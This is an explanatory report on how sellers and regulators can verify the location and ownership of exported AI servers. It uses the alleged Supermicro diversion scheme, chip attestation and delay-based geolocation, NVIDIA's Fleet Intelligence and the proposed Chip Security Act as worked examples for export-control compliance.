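The inspector can also compare the total with the power capacity in the customer's lease. At full load 184 servers need about 1.8 megawatts, plus more for cooling, so a one-megawatt contract can't support that many busy servers. The landlord's bill is better evidence than the customer's copy of the lease, because the landlord measures the electricity that the tenant pays for.

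Boxed servers are harder to check because they draw no power for a meter to record and cannot attest. The inspector should choose boxes at random, open them, look at the boards inside, and have at least a few of the machines moved to a rack and switched on. This is inconvenient for the customer, so the seller may need a contract clause requiring it. The maker can supply the weight of a packed server, because a replica with no chips or heat sinks will probably be too light.

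### Why a bigger sample does not rescue a weak check

The calculations so far assume that the inspector will notice any missing server. The inspector will notice an empty slot, but if the customer has filled it with a substitute, the check must be able to tell the substitute from the real server.

Let q be the chance that one check recognises a substitute. A randomly chosen slot then has a substitute with probability f, and the inspector recognises it with probability q, so each check succeeds with probability fq. The chance of at least one success becomes:

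1 − (1 − fq)^n

The table below uses 2,000 servers, of which 5% are substitutes.

| Chance that one check recognises a substitute (q) | Chance of noticing with 58 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 50% | 77% | 119 |
| 10% | 25% | 598 |
| 1% | 3% | 5,990 |

If each check had a 1% chance of recognising a substitute, the inspector would need three times as many checks as there are servers. Checking every server once would give a 63% chance of recognising at least one of the 100 substitutes.

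It pays to spend the time on better checks. Suppose that reading a label takes five minutes and recognises a substitute 10% of the time, while switching the server on and asking its chips for attestation takes fifteen minutes and succeeds 95% of the time. The inspector would need about 50 hours of label reading to reach 95% confidence. With attestation, 62 checks and about 16 hours would do. (The times and success rates are made up, but the comparison holds for any similar figures.)

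Even this overstates how well the weak check works. The formula assumes that each check is an independent chance to spot a fake. In practice, one workshop probably made all the substitutes, and the same inspector looks at them in the same way, so an inspector who misses the first replica will probably miss the next 57.

Suppose there is an even chance that the inspector knows what to look for. An inspector who knows will spot any replica, and one who doesn't will spot none. On average q is 50%, so the formula gives a near certainty of detection after a few hundred checks. But the true chance of detection can never exceed 50%, however many servers the inspector checks, because an inspector who doesn't know what to look for will miss every replica.

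Inspectors can compensate for the limits of one check by adding another that fails for a different reason. Measuring power draw can expose a convincing replica, because the replica draws no power, but a server that does draw power may hold the wrong chips. Using two such checks on 60 servers is usually more useful than using one of them on 600.

### The Supermicro indictment

The most detailed public account of a staged inspection comes from a case that federal prosecutors in New York announced on 19 March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name or charge Supermicro,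 but the company has confirmed that all three were associated with it. Only Sun has since pleaded guilty, and the account below consists of allegations.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants had an unnamed Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers as though for its own use. The servers went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Supermicro's compliance staff received false documents showing that Company-1 was keeping the servers.

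Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, and only "many" of those were assembled in the United States. At least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors say that Company-1 was a front and that massive quantities reached China, but $510 million is the only figure they give for servers already diverted. Headlines often give the $2.5 billion total as the amount smuggled.

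Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* offers a reason for the rush in those weeks. Liaw allegedly wrote to a Company-1 executive in January, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement was due to take effect in mid-May, but BIS dropped it.

The number of servers is less clear. At a quarter of a million dollars each, $510 million would buy about 2,000. In the U.S. Department of Justice's national announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers", but the announcement also says the defendants staged "thousands" of replicas. The real servers may have cost more than that each, since some held B200 chips, which are newer than the H100.

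According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, and Liaw and Chang then worked to lift the holds. Salespeople would not want to lose Company-1. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* cites the indictment's figure of $99.7 million in revenue from the company in one quarter of 2024, which made it Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer. CRN also quotes the allegation that the defendants pressed compliance staff to approve shipments.

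The August 2025 audit seems to have failed before anyone checked the server labels. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. TechRadar reported the allegation that the auditor was away from the site during the audit, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. A CNN report carried by the Californian broadcaster KION adds that the auditor instead received photographs and videos of the staged servers.

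A sample of 58 is meant for detecting a customer that has lost one server in twenty. Here, if the allegations are right, the real servers had already gone and nearly everything in the warehouse was a replica. An inspector on site would very probably have exposed the scheme by opening and switching on one randomly chosen box.

| What prosecutors allege | The check that answers it |
| --- | --- |
| Non-working replicas in the maker's boxes | Open boxes chosen at random and run the machines |
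| Labels and serial-number stickers moved onto the replicas | Ask the chips for attestation and match them with the build record |
| An auditor who stayed away and worked from pictures | Send two people, and ask the landlord for its record of who entered |
| A defendant posing as a law firm's assistant | Get names in advance and ring the firm |
| False leases that made Company-1's data-centre space look sufficient | Ask the landlord about the lease and the electricity supply |

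The leases may have been the easiest of these to test. If $2.5 billion bought about 10,000 servers, running them would take about 100 megawatts, around a fourteenth of Malaysia's data-centre capacity. A customer with that much equipment should have a landlord, a power contract and a lot of cooling equipment, and an auditor could have asked to see them without counting any servers. Company-1 could have said the servers were still in storage, but it would have had to explain why it kept buying more.

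### The suspected buyer and the state of the case

Prosecutors have not identified Company-1. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), citing unnamed sources, named it as OBON Corp., a Bangkok company behind much of Thailand's national AI effort, and said that the Chinese group Alibaba was one of several end customers. A Reuters story in The Star, *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), said that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

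Quartz (2026) noted that US authorities had not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Alibaba said it had no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and had never used banned NVIDIA chips in its data centres. A seller dealing with OBON today would still have a red flag to resolve, because it cannot ignore a press report that names a customer.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, covering export control violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The March charges did not include the obstruction count. Prosecutors had alleged that he made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the December 2025 inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads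 guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that he entered a plea agreement whose terms are not public and will be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang is still a fugitive. Sun's plea makes it much harder to doubt that there was a scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did.

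Supermicro's own investigation ended in August 2026. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, but that the company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development. The company published few details of the investigation, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was. Investigators in Taiwan have also questioned Supermicro employees. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reported in November that Singapore was investigating too and had complained of limited cooperation, which Supermicro disputed.

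In 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor, a board member led a review that examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence of diversion. Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was already under way. If 5% of the company's transactions had been diversions, a random sample of 11 would have had a 57% chance of including none of them. The reviewers were also reading paperwork, which the defendants had allegedly falsified.

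### Photographs and the report

The inspector should leave with evidence that another person can check. Avellar and Grunewald propose photographs tagged with the time and location, along with screenshots of the matching inventory records. A good photograph shows the serial number and the rack position in one frame. Satellite positioning often fails inside a data hall, so the inspector should also photograph the building from the street and the route to the hall.

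The inspector has to take the photographs personally. In the August 2025 audit, the pictures allegedly came from the people being inspected, and a location stamp would not have helped much because the warehouse was at the expected location. Where the operator bans cameras, the inspector can write down the numbers and have a landlord's employee sign the sheet.

Avellar and Grunewald say the final report should contain the number of chips verified and their serial numbers, any discrepancies, the customer's explanations, proposed corrections and recommendations for further review. It also needs to say plainly how the inspector chose the sample, when the customer learned of it, which test each server passed and which servers nobody could reach. Without these details, "We verified 58 servers" could mean that the inspector attested 464 chips or that somebody only saw the stickers on 58 servers.

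An entry for the 184 servers in Johor might read as follows. The inspectors read the labels on all 184, and 183 matched the list. They found the other server two slots from its place on the rack map, and a repair ticket explained the move. They picked 60 servers at random to disconnect from the network, switch to a test program and check by chip attestation. Fifty-seven passed. One had eight chips that matched no record, and it was one of two servers whose boards the auditor already wanted to trace. A renter was using the other two in the sample, and the operator offered to make them available at six the next morning. The report should leave the results for those two open until someone has checked them, even if that delays the report.

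### What a passed visit is worth later

If a server attests in Johor while its network cable is unplugged, it is not in Shenzhen that day. This is strong evidence of location, much stronger than an invoice. It covers the servers that the inspector tested and, within the limits of the sample, the rest of the list.

A visit shows very little about the day before. The customer could have borrowed the servers for it, though borrowing machines with the right serial numbers is difficult unless the customer or an associate has them nearby. Renters' records and the rack's electricity readings for the previous month would help, because servers brought in for the visit would have no earlier history there.

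An inspection doesn't ensure that the servers stay in the data centre. The customer can sell them the next day, and may feel safer doing so with a clean report on file. An inspector can make this harder by putting numbered seals on boxed servers, since nobody has a good reason to open a box except to install the machine. Seals are less useful on running servers because technicians have to get inside the machines.

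Repeat visits help if the customer cannot predict them. If the inspector comes every January, a customer that diverts its servers in February has eleven months before the next visit, and it can have replicas ready each January. If visits instead fall at random, averaging two a year, the chance of at least one in any three months is about 39%. The customer might still avoid a visit for a while, but it can't arrange to have replicas in place only on the day of an inspection.

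An audit can come months after the servers are gone. The indictment alleges that the $510 million of servers had left by mid-May 2025, and the audit took place in August. An honest audit would not have brought them back, but it would have given Supermicro a reason to refuse Company-1's next order. It would also have let investigators start three months after the servers left, instead of seven months after, when the Commerce Department inspected in December.

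An inspector also sees only the places they visit. Avellar and Grunewald compare this to nuclear inspections in the 1980s, when the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on checking facilities mechanically, which contributed to its missing Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began to weigh everything it knew about a country. The equivalent for servers is to keep reading trade records, the press and the customer's other orders between visits.

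The seller's legal position can also change after a visit. If a visit in March finds nothing wrong, it is good evidence that the seller made a serious inquiry and had no reason to doubt the customer at the time. If a freight agent reports in June that the customer has booked 40 heavy crates to Hong Kong, the seller has a new red flag that the March report does not resolve.

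## Checking servers without a visit

Inspecting the hall in Johor takes two people one day and shows where the servers were on that day. Remote checks usually give weaker evidence, but an auditor can repeat them monthly or even daily, and can use them at sites where a second visit would cost too much. The checks still need the operator's cooperation, because somebody on site has to carry the camera, pull out the chip or install the software.

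### Live video

In what Avellar and Grunewald call an auditor-directed walkthrough, one of the operator's employees carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives instructions over a live link. The employee shows the outside of the building, the hall, the rack labels, the serial numbers and the screens of the management software. The auditor picks servers from the sellers' list during the call and can ask the employee to open one.

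In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the auditor received finished photographs and videos, which the hosts had plenty of time to stage. Giving instructions live removes that time, but footage can still be faked because AI software can now generate video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest asking the employee to do something unplanned, such as holding up a code that the auditor has just made up. They also want the auditor to control the encrypted link, and the camera to attach signed time and location data to the footage.

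Even genuine footage mostly shows the outside of a server. A replica with a good label looks as convincing on video as it does in the hall, and the auditor cannot lift it or feel whether warm air is coming out of the back. It helps to have the employee unplug the network cable on camera and run the attestation test an inspector would use on site. Video and attestation together come close to a visit, provided the footage is real. In fake footage, the cable may not really be unplugged, and the response on the screen could come from a chip somewhere else, such as Shenzhen.

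Fixed cameras can watch the racks between visits. Nuclear inspectors have long used them, and in Iraq the UN Special Commission installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. For data halls, Avellar and Grunewald propose cameras that carry a cryptographic identity certificate, each placed in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one without being seen. Laser scanners around the racks could add a second alarm.

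A fixed camera might record a server leaving, which an annual visit would miss. But a technician could still remove the chips during what looks like a repair, and renters may object to permanent filming. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of both kinds of video check as medium and that of on-site inspection as high.

### Asking for a chip back

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS pick chips at random by serial number and ask the customer to send them in within 24 to 48 hours. An established courier would take each chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where trained staff would check it and send it back. BIS could lend the customer a replacement. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation or an on-site audit.

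BIS would first need a registry of chips and owners, which it doesn't have. A server maker could write a similar right into its own contracts and use its repair centre for the checks. The centre would preferably be in the customer's country, since sending a chip abroad would be a reexport and might need a licence.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small, because data centres already replace about nine of every 2,000 such chips a year. That holds only if requests are rare. A seller would have to ask for about 58 chips, more than six years of ordinary replacements, to have a 95% chance of noticing that 5% of 2,000 were missing. Asking for nine would give it a 37% chance. Rare requests work much better against a customer that has shipped nearly everything to China, as Company-1 allegedly did, because almost any serial number the seller picked would belong to a missing chip.

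The 48-hour deadline might also give a customer time to carry back a diverted chip it still controls, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. Recovering a chip it had sold to a stranger would be much harder. In the 72-chip racks, which hold four chips per tray, the operator would probably have to ship the whole tray.

### How a chip proves its identity

Each advanced AI chip contains a private key, a secret number that is supposed to stay inside the chip. The maker's certificate contains a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. To test a chip, the auditor sends it a random number. The chip signs and returns the number with a record of the firmware it is running, and the auditor checks the signature with the public key. Since the number is new each time, the operator can't pass off an old response as a current one.

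A valid response shows that a particular genuine chip is switched on, but by itself it doesn't show where the chip is or who is using it. A chip in Shenzhen would produce an equally valid signature.

The test depends on the key remaining secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this the main security issue for remote location checks, since anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. They were thinking of governments trying to deceive each other, but a small reseller is much less likely to extract hundreds of keys, one chip at a time.

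### Timing the response

Delay-based location adds timing to the test. A landmark server, a trusted computer whose location the auditor knows, sends the random number and measures how long the signed response takes to arrive.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to go out and back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d in kilometres cannot be more than:

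d ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t

A round trip of 3 ms puts the chip within 300 km of the landmark server. For a landmark server in Singapore, the shortest possible times are roughly as follows:

| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip through fibre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Johor Bahru | 25 km | 0.25 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,400 km | 14 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
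| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms |

Real responses take longer because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius of the area where the chip could be. A chip that hasn't been tampered with can therefore look farther away than it is, but not nearer. A fast response is strong evidence that the chip is close, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away.

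Timing also exposes the forwarding trick, which an on-site inspector prevents by unplugging the network cable. If a computer in Johor passed the random number to a chip in Shenzhen, the signed response would be valid but would take at least 26 ms. The computer in Johor could sign the response itself only if someone had extracted the chip's key.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that evaders could distort the timing by sending traffic on a detour to hide where a chip is, or by using private high-speed lines to make it seem closer. Private lines work if the auditor estimates distance from typical internet speeds. For example, if ordinary traffic from Shenzhen takes 45 ms, a 27 ms response over a private line might look as though it came from Thailand. It would not fool an auditor who uses the physical limit, because 27 ms is long enough for a response from Shenzhen. Even a straight-line radio link,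 at 300 km per millisecond, would need 17 ms.

Someone who gained control of a landmark server could report false times, so the auditor needs several. Using several would also narrow down the location, since the chip must lie within the permitted distance of each one.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's early study of the method, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, found it harder to fake than satellite positioning. But it is much less precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small network delays greatly affect the estimate.

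This precision is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China. But Johor Bahru is so close to Singapore that the method might not show which side of the border a server is on, and it could not reliably tell two neighbouring data centres apart. The timing would also hardly change if the Johor cloud company sold a server to the tenant across the corridor.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The high figure is about the price of 50 H100 servers. IAPS had estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, presumably with far fewer landmark servers. Developers have demonstrated a rudimentary version on H100 chips.

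### Servers that cannot respond

A chip has to be switched on and connected to a network before anyone can time its responses, so this check can't locate a chip in an aeroplane, a warehouse or a smuggler's van. In the hypothetical order of 250 servers, the 184 in the racks could respond, but the 18 in boxes and the two at the repair centre could not. The six at the cloud company's second site could also respond, and their response times might show where they are if that site is far enough from Johor.

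A chip that doesn't respond may be in China or may just be packed away in a box. A smuggler has no reason to connect a diverted server to the auditor's landmark server, so the method will rarely catch a chip responding from Shanghai. It is mostly useful for confirming where honest customers' chips are, which leaves inspectors fewer servers to look for in person.

To make that list useful, the seller should set a deadline for each server's first response. If Supermicro had required every server it delivered to Company-1 to respond from Southeast Asia within 60 days, the servers that allegedly left for China by mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-July, before the staged audit in August. Some honest customers would miss the deadline too, because some data centres leave servers in boxes for months and some secure sites never connect their machines to the internet. The seller would have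 to check those customers another way.

### What Fleet Intelligence does

NVIDIA announced monitoring software in December 2025 and later named it Fleet Intelligence. In its launch post, NVIDIA described it as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" to help data-centre operators spot overheating, errors and wasted capacity. NVIDIA also said in the post that its chips have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

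The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the machine's temperature, power draw, errors and workload and sends them to a service that NVIDIA hosts, but it can't change the machine's settings. NVIDIA said in May 2026 that the service also runs an attestation check every day, or on demand. The chip signs measurements of its own firmware, and an NVIDIA server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

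That check works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. On an H100 or H200, the agent can report what it finds, but the service doesn't verify the chip's identity. Many of the servers installed in Southeast Asia before 2025 must contain those older chips. NVIDIA could perhaps extend the check to them, since developers have used the H100's attestation feature in location tests.

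NVIDIA has published less about how the software locates a server. Citing Reuters, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* that the software times the traffic between the customer's machines and NVIDIA's servers, and locates the machines about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. NVIDIA told Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in.

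The customer sets the location shown on its dashboard. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, operators sort their machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, and a new machine appears as "Unassigned" until somebody places it in one. An operator could therefore label a server "Johor" wherever it was. An auditor who sees a location in a Fleet Intelligence report should ask whether NVIDIA measured it or the customer entered it.

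| Information | Where it comes from | What a dishonest operator could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity of a Blackwell or Vera Rubin chip | The chip's own signature | Very little without extracting the key |
| Identity of an H100 or H200 chip | The agent's report | Run an altered agent |
| Compute zone | The operator | Enter the wrong place |
| NVIDIA's estimate of the location | Reportedly, the timing of network traffic | Send the traffic through a computer in another country |
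| Past temperature, power and workload | The agent's reports | Alter them, or shorten the time the service keeps them |

The operator also decides whether the software runs. The *Usage* page of NVIDIA's agent manual gives one command to stop the agent and another to remove its credentials, after which it sends nothing until someone enrols it again. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change the period. A seller relying on these records should have the customer agree to keep the agent running and not to change the retention period, and should ask about any gaps in the data.

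NVIDIA hosts the data, but Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the company doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. The dashboard belongs to the operator's account, so a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell would have to ask the operator for an inventory report. The operator can download one as a spreadsheet, which anyone can edit, so the auditor should ask to see the dashboard itself during a video call.

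The records could supply the power history that a single visit can't. They are weak evidence of who the renters are, because the agent collects data about the machines, and a busy chip looks much the same whether its renter is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

### From voluntary tool to condition of sale

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol too.

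On 30 November NVIDIA went further and announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power) to use the software. CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* that the requirement would apply to "some" overseas providers. NVIDIA says the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

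The 100,000 chips would fill about 12,500 eight-chip servers, not many more than Company-1 alone may have bought from Supermicro. NVIDIA has not published the total number of its chips in use, so outsiders cannot work out what share the tool covers. The 100,000 also include American customers' chips, which were never the main worry.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that NVIDIA will also continue "post-shipment verifications at customer sites". These visits matter for servers that can't respond remotely. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American NVIDIA partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed screening. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval for chips.

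NVIDIA has left out most of the details an auditor would want. Voltgrid News noted that the company had not given a start date, said which chip generations the requirement covers, or explained what happens to an operator that refuses. NVIDIA also did not say whether BIS will get the data outside an audit.

Even a more detailed requirement would miss some buyers, because it applies only to companies that rent out computing power. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 ordered servers as though for its own use, and a front company could do the same and stay outside the rule. The Blackwell rack that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai contains chips that can attest, but the company holding it had no reason to install the agent.

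In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) said NVIDIA had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because the problem was too complex, and that government and industry would have to work together.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require every maker of advanced AI chips to do some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers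 push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed. Eastland reported that congressional leaders were expected to release the final defence package within days. As of 5 December neither chamber had voted on it, so sellers have no duty under the Act yet.

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House bill refers to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, and doesn't prescribe a technology. It would accept inspections of data centres, statements by companies about where their chips are, or timed signals from the chips themselves. (Some accounts call the company statements "attestations", but they are promises on paper and involve no cryptography.)

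Chipmakers would also have to tell the government about credible signs of diversion. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Commerce Department would study further safeguards.

The choice of mechanism may matter more than whether the bill passes. If the department accepts company statements, honest sellers will do some extra paperwork and front companies will sign false statements. A rule requiring timed signals from each chip would be much harder to evade. CSET concluded in September 2026 that signals were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

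### Should location checks be compulsory?

One argument for requiring location verification by law is that customers with nothing to hide will install the software voluntarily but smugglers won't, and a seller that insists on it may lose business to a competitor that doesn't. A legal duty would also weaken sellers' current incentive not to look for missing servers. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued for making location verification standard practice.

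The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is much weaker now. Foster said in November that NVIDIA's technical staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA did not confirm his account, but later that month it made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers.

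"Untested" is still partly fair. Fleet Intelligence mostly covers chips whose owners chose to enrol, so its use shows that the software runs at scale but not that it would withstand people trying to deceive it. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, accepts that checks in software or firmware are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, which it says would need much more research. It argues that software checks would still deter large diversions, since a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips at once. That seems right for a scheme like the one alleged at Supermicro, but less convincing for someone moving eight chips.

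A more lasting objection is that such checks may make foreign buyers distrust the hardware. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over claims that its H20 chip, a weaker model for the Chinese market, had location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). NVIDIA denied that the chip had any such features. It argued publicly that a kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control", unlike optional software such as a phone finder (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Fleet Intelligence fit that description of optional software, but it is less optional for a neocloud that cannot buy chips without it.

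The bill does address the fear of remote shutdown. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group adds that data centres without an internet connection could use periodic on-site audits instead. A buyer whose only worry is that Washington could switch off its servers should therefore be able to accept the bill as written.

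It may be less reassured by the stricter law that Foster has said he will propose in 2027. Under it, advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. This would address a weakness of the Chip Security Act, since finding a smuggled server in Shanghai does not bring it back or stop it running. It would also give the United States much of the control that NVIDIA told its customers was not built into its chips.

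## Finding out who owns, runs and rents the servers

Even if all 184 servers in the Johor hall pass every test of identity and location, a company in Shenzhen might still own the cloud company that bought them, run them from its own office or rent every one of them. In each case it could use their computing power, and counting the servers would not reveal this.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that sellers check customers more thoroughly in high-risk cases, such as when an order doesn't suit the buyer's business. They rate these checks as moderately effective, and say the checks screen buyers before a sale but don't provide continuing supervision. The Johor company may have changed hands since it placed its order in May 2025, so an auditor has to repeat the checks.

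### Who owns the customer

The auditor uses the customer's registration number to buy its entry from the official company register, since the customer could alter its own copy. Singapore and Malaysia sell these entries to anyone for a small fee. If a shareholder is another company, the auditor looks that one up too, and continues until the chain ends in people, a government or a listed company. If the chain runs through a place such as the British Virgin Islands, where the public can't look up shareholders, the auditor depends from there on what the customer provides.

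The person at the end of the chain, who ultimately owns or controls the company, is its beneficial owner. Suppose a man in Shenzhen owns 70% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of the Johor company. His share of the Johor company's profits is:

0.70 × 0.60 = 42%

Despite this minority stake, he can decide what the Johor company does with the servers, because he controls the holding company that controls it. The auditor has to find out who controls each company in the chain as well as multiply the shares.

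The next step is to find the headquarters of the ultimate parent. The older ownership control depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, which a shareholder's citizenship doesn't determine. A Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and runs a company from there may own an ordinary Singaporean business. The questions that BIS now expects data centres to ask about their renters, as quoted by Holland & Knight, also cover ownership or control by "persons located in" a restricted country, which would include an owner living in Shenzhen. A registered address is weak evidence of where a company has its headquarters, because a company can rent one by the month. It is more useful to know where the senior managers work and who approves large payments.

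Both countries require a company to have at least one director who lives there, so foreign owners often pay a local professional to sit on the board. These nominee directors are legal and common. Since 2025, Singapore's register has shown which directors are nominees, but not whom they represent. The auditor can look up what else the directors do, since someone who sits on 80 boards probably doesn't run the company, and should ask to meet the person who does.

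| What the auditor wants to know | On the public register in Singapore and Malaysia? | What depends on the customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age, registered address, former names | Yes | Where the managers work |
| Directors | Yes | Who instructs them |
| Shareholders | The registered ones | Anyone they hold the shares for |
| Beneficial owners | No, companies report them to the government only | A signed statement and identity documents |
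| Accounts | For most larger companies | Anything since the last filing |
| Loans secured on the company's property | Yes | Unsecured loans and deposits from renters |
| Operating contract and renters | No | All of it |

### Money, blacklists and the size of the order

A company can hide its owner more easily than it can hide where several hundred million dollars came from. The seller already knows which bank account paid the invoice. If the account belongs to somebody other than the buyer, the seller should find out why. If it belongs to the buyer, the auditor can ask for the loan agreement or the bank statements from the weeks before the payment. Cloud companies often finance servers with advance payments from a large renter. This is normal, and the auditor can use the payment to identify who is likely to use the servers.

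Searching the blacklists is quick by comparison. Avellar and Grunewald would have sellers check the customer's name against five US lists, including the Entity List, the list of foreign military end users and the Treasury's sanctions lists. Software can do this and search for links between companies at the same time, but the results are only as good as its data. The searcher needs former names and Chinese-language names as well as current ones. A clean result can also become outdated. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but blacklisted it only in November 2026, so a seller who searched for the name in 2025 would have found nothing.

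Then the auditor asks whether the order fits the business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory that wants an unusually large amount of computing, which ought to raise questions. They rate this check as weak, because an evader can set up or buy a company whose stated business explains the purchase. For AI servers, the obvious choice is a cloud company, which can justify almost any number of them. It is better to compare the order with facts that cost money to fake. A cloud company that buys 250 servers should have about 2.5 megawatts of electricity under contract, staff who can run the machines, and renters who have signed or are close to signing.

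### Who runs the machines

The owner may hire an operator under a contract that gives the operator most of the control. The auditor should find out who holds the administrator passwords, who can move or replace a server, who chooses the renters and who keeps the income. If a Chinese company's engineers hold the passwords and the contract reserves every server for that company until the hardware wears out, a Malaysian owner has kept little more than the scrap value.

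A seller usually sees only the documents that the customer chooses to show, and a side letter may change their terms. During a visit, an inspector can ask the technicians on duty who employs them and whom they call when a server fails. They are likely to answer truthfully because they don't know what the contract says. The inspector can also check whether the administrator accounts on a few servers match the contract, since the operator can display these accounts without opening any renter's data.

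### Adding up one renter's access

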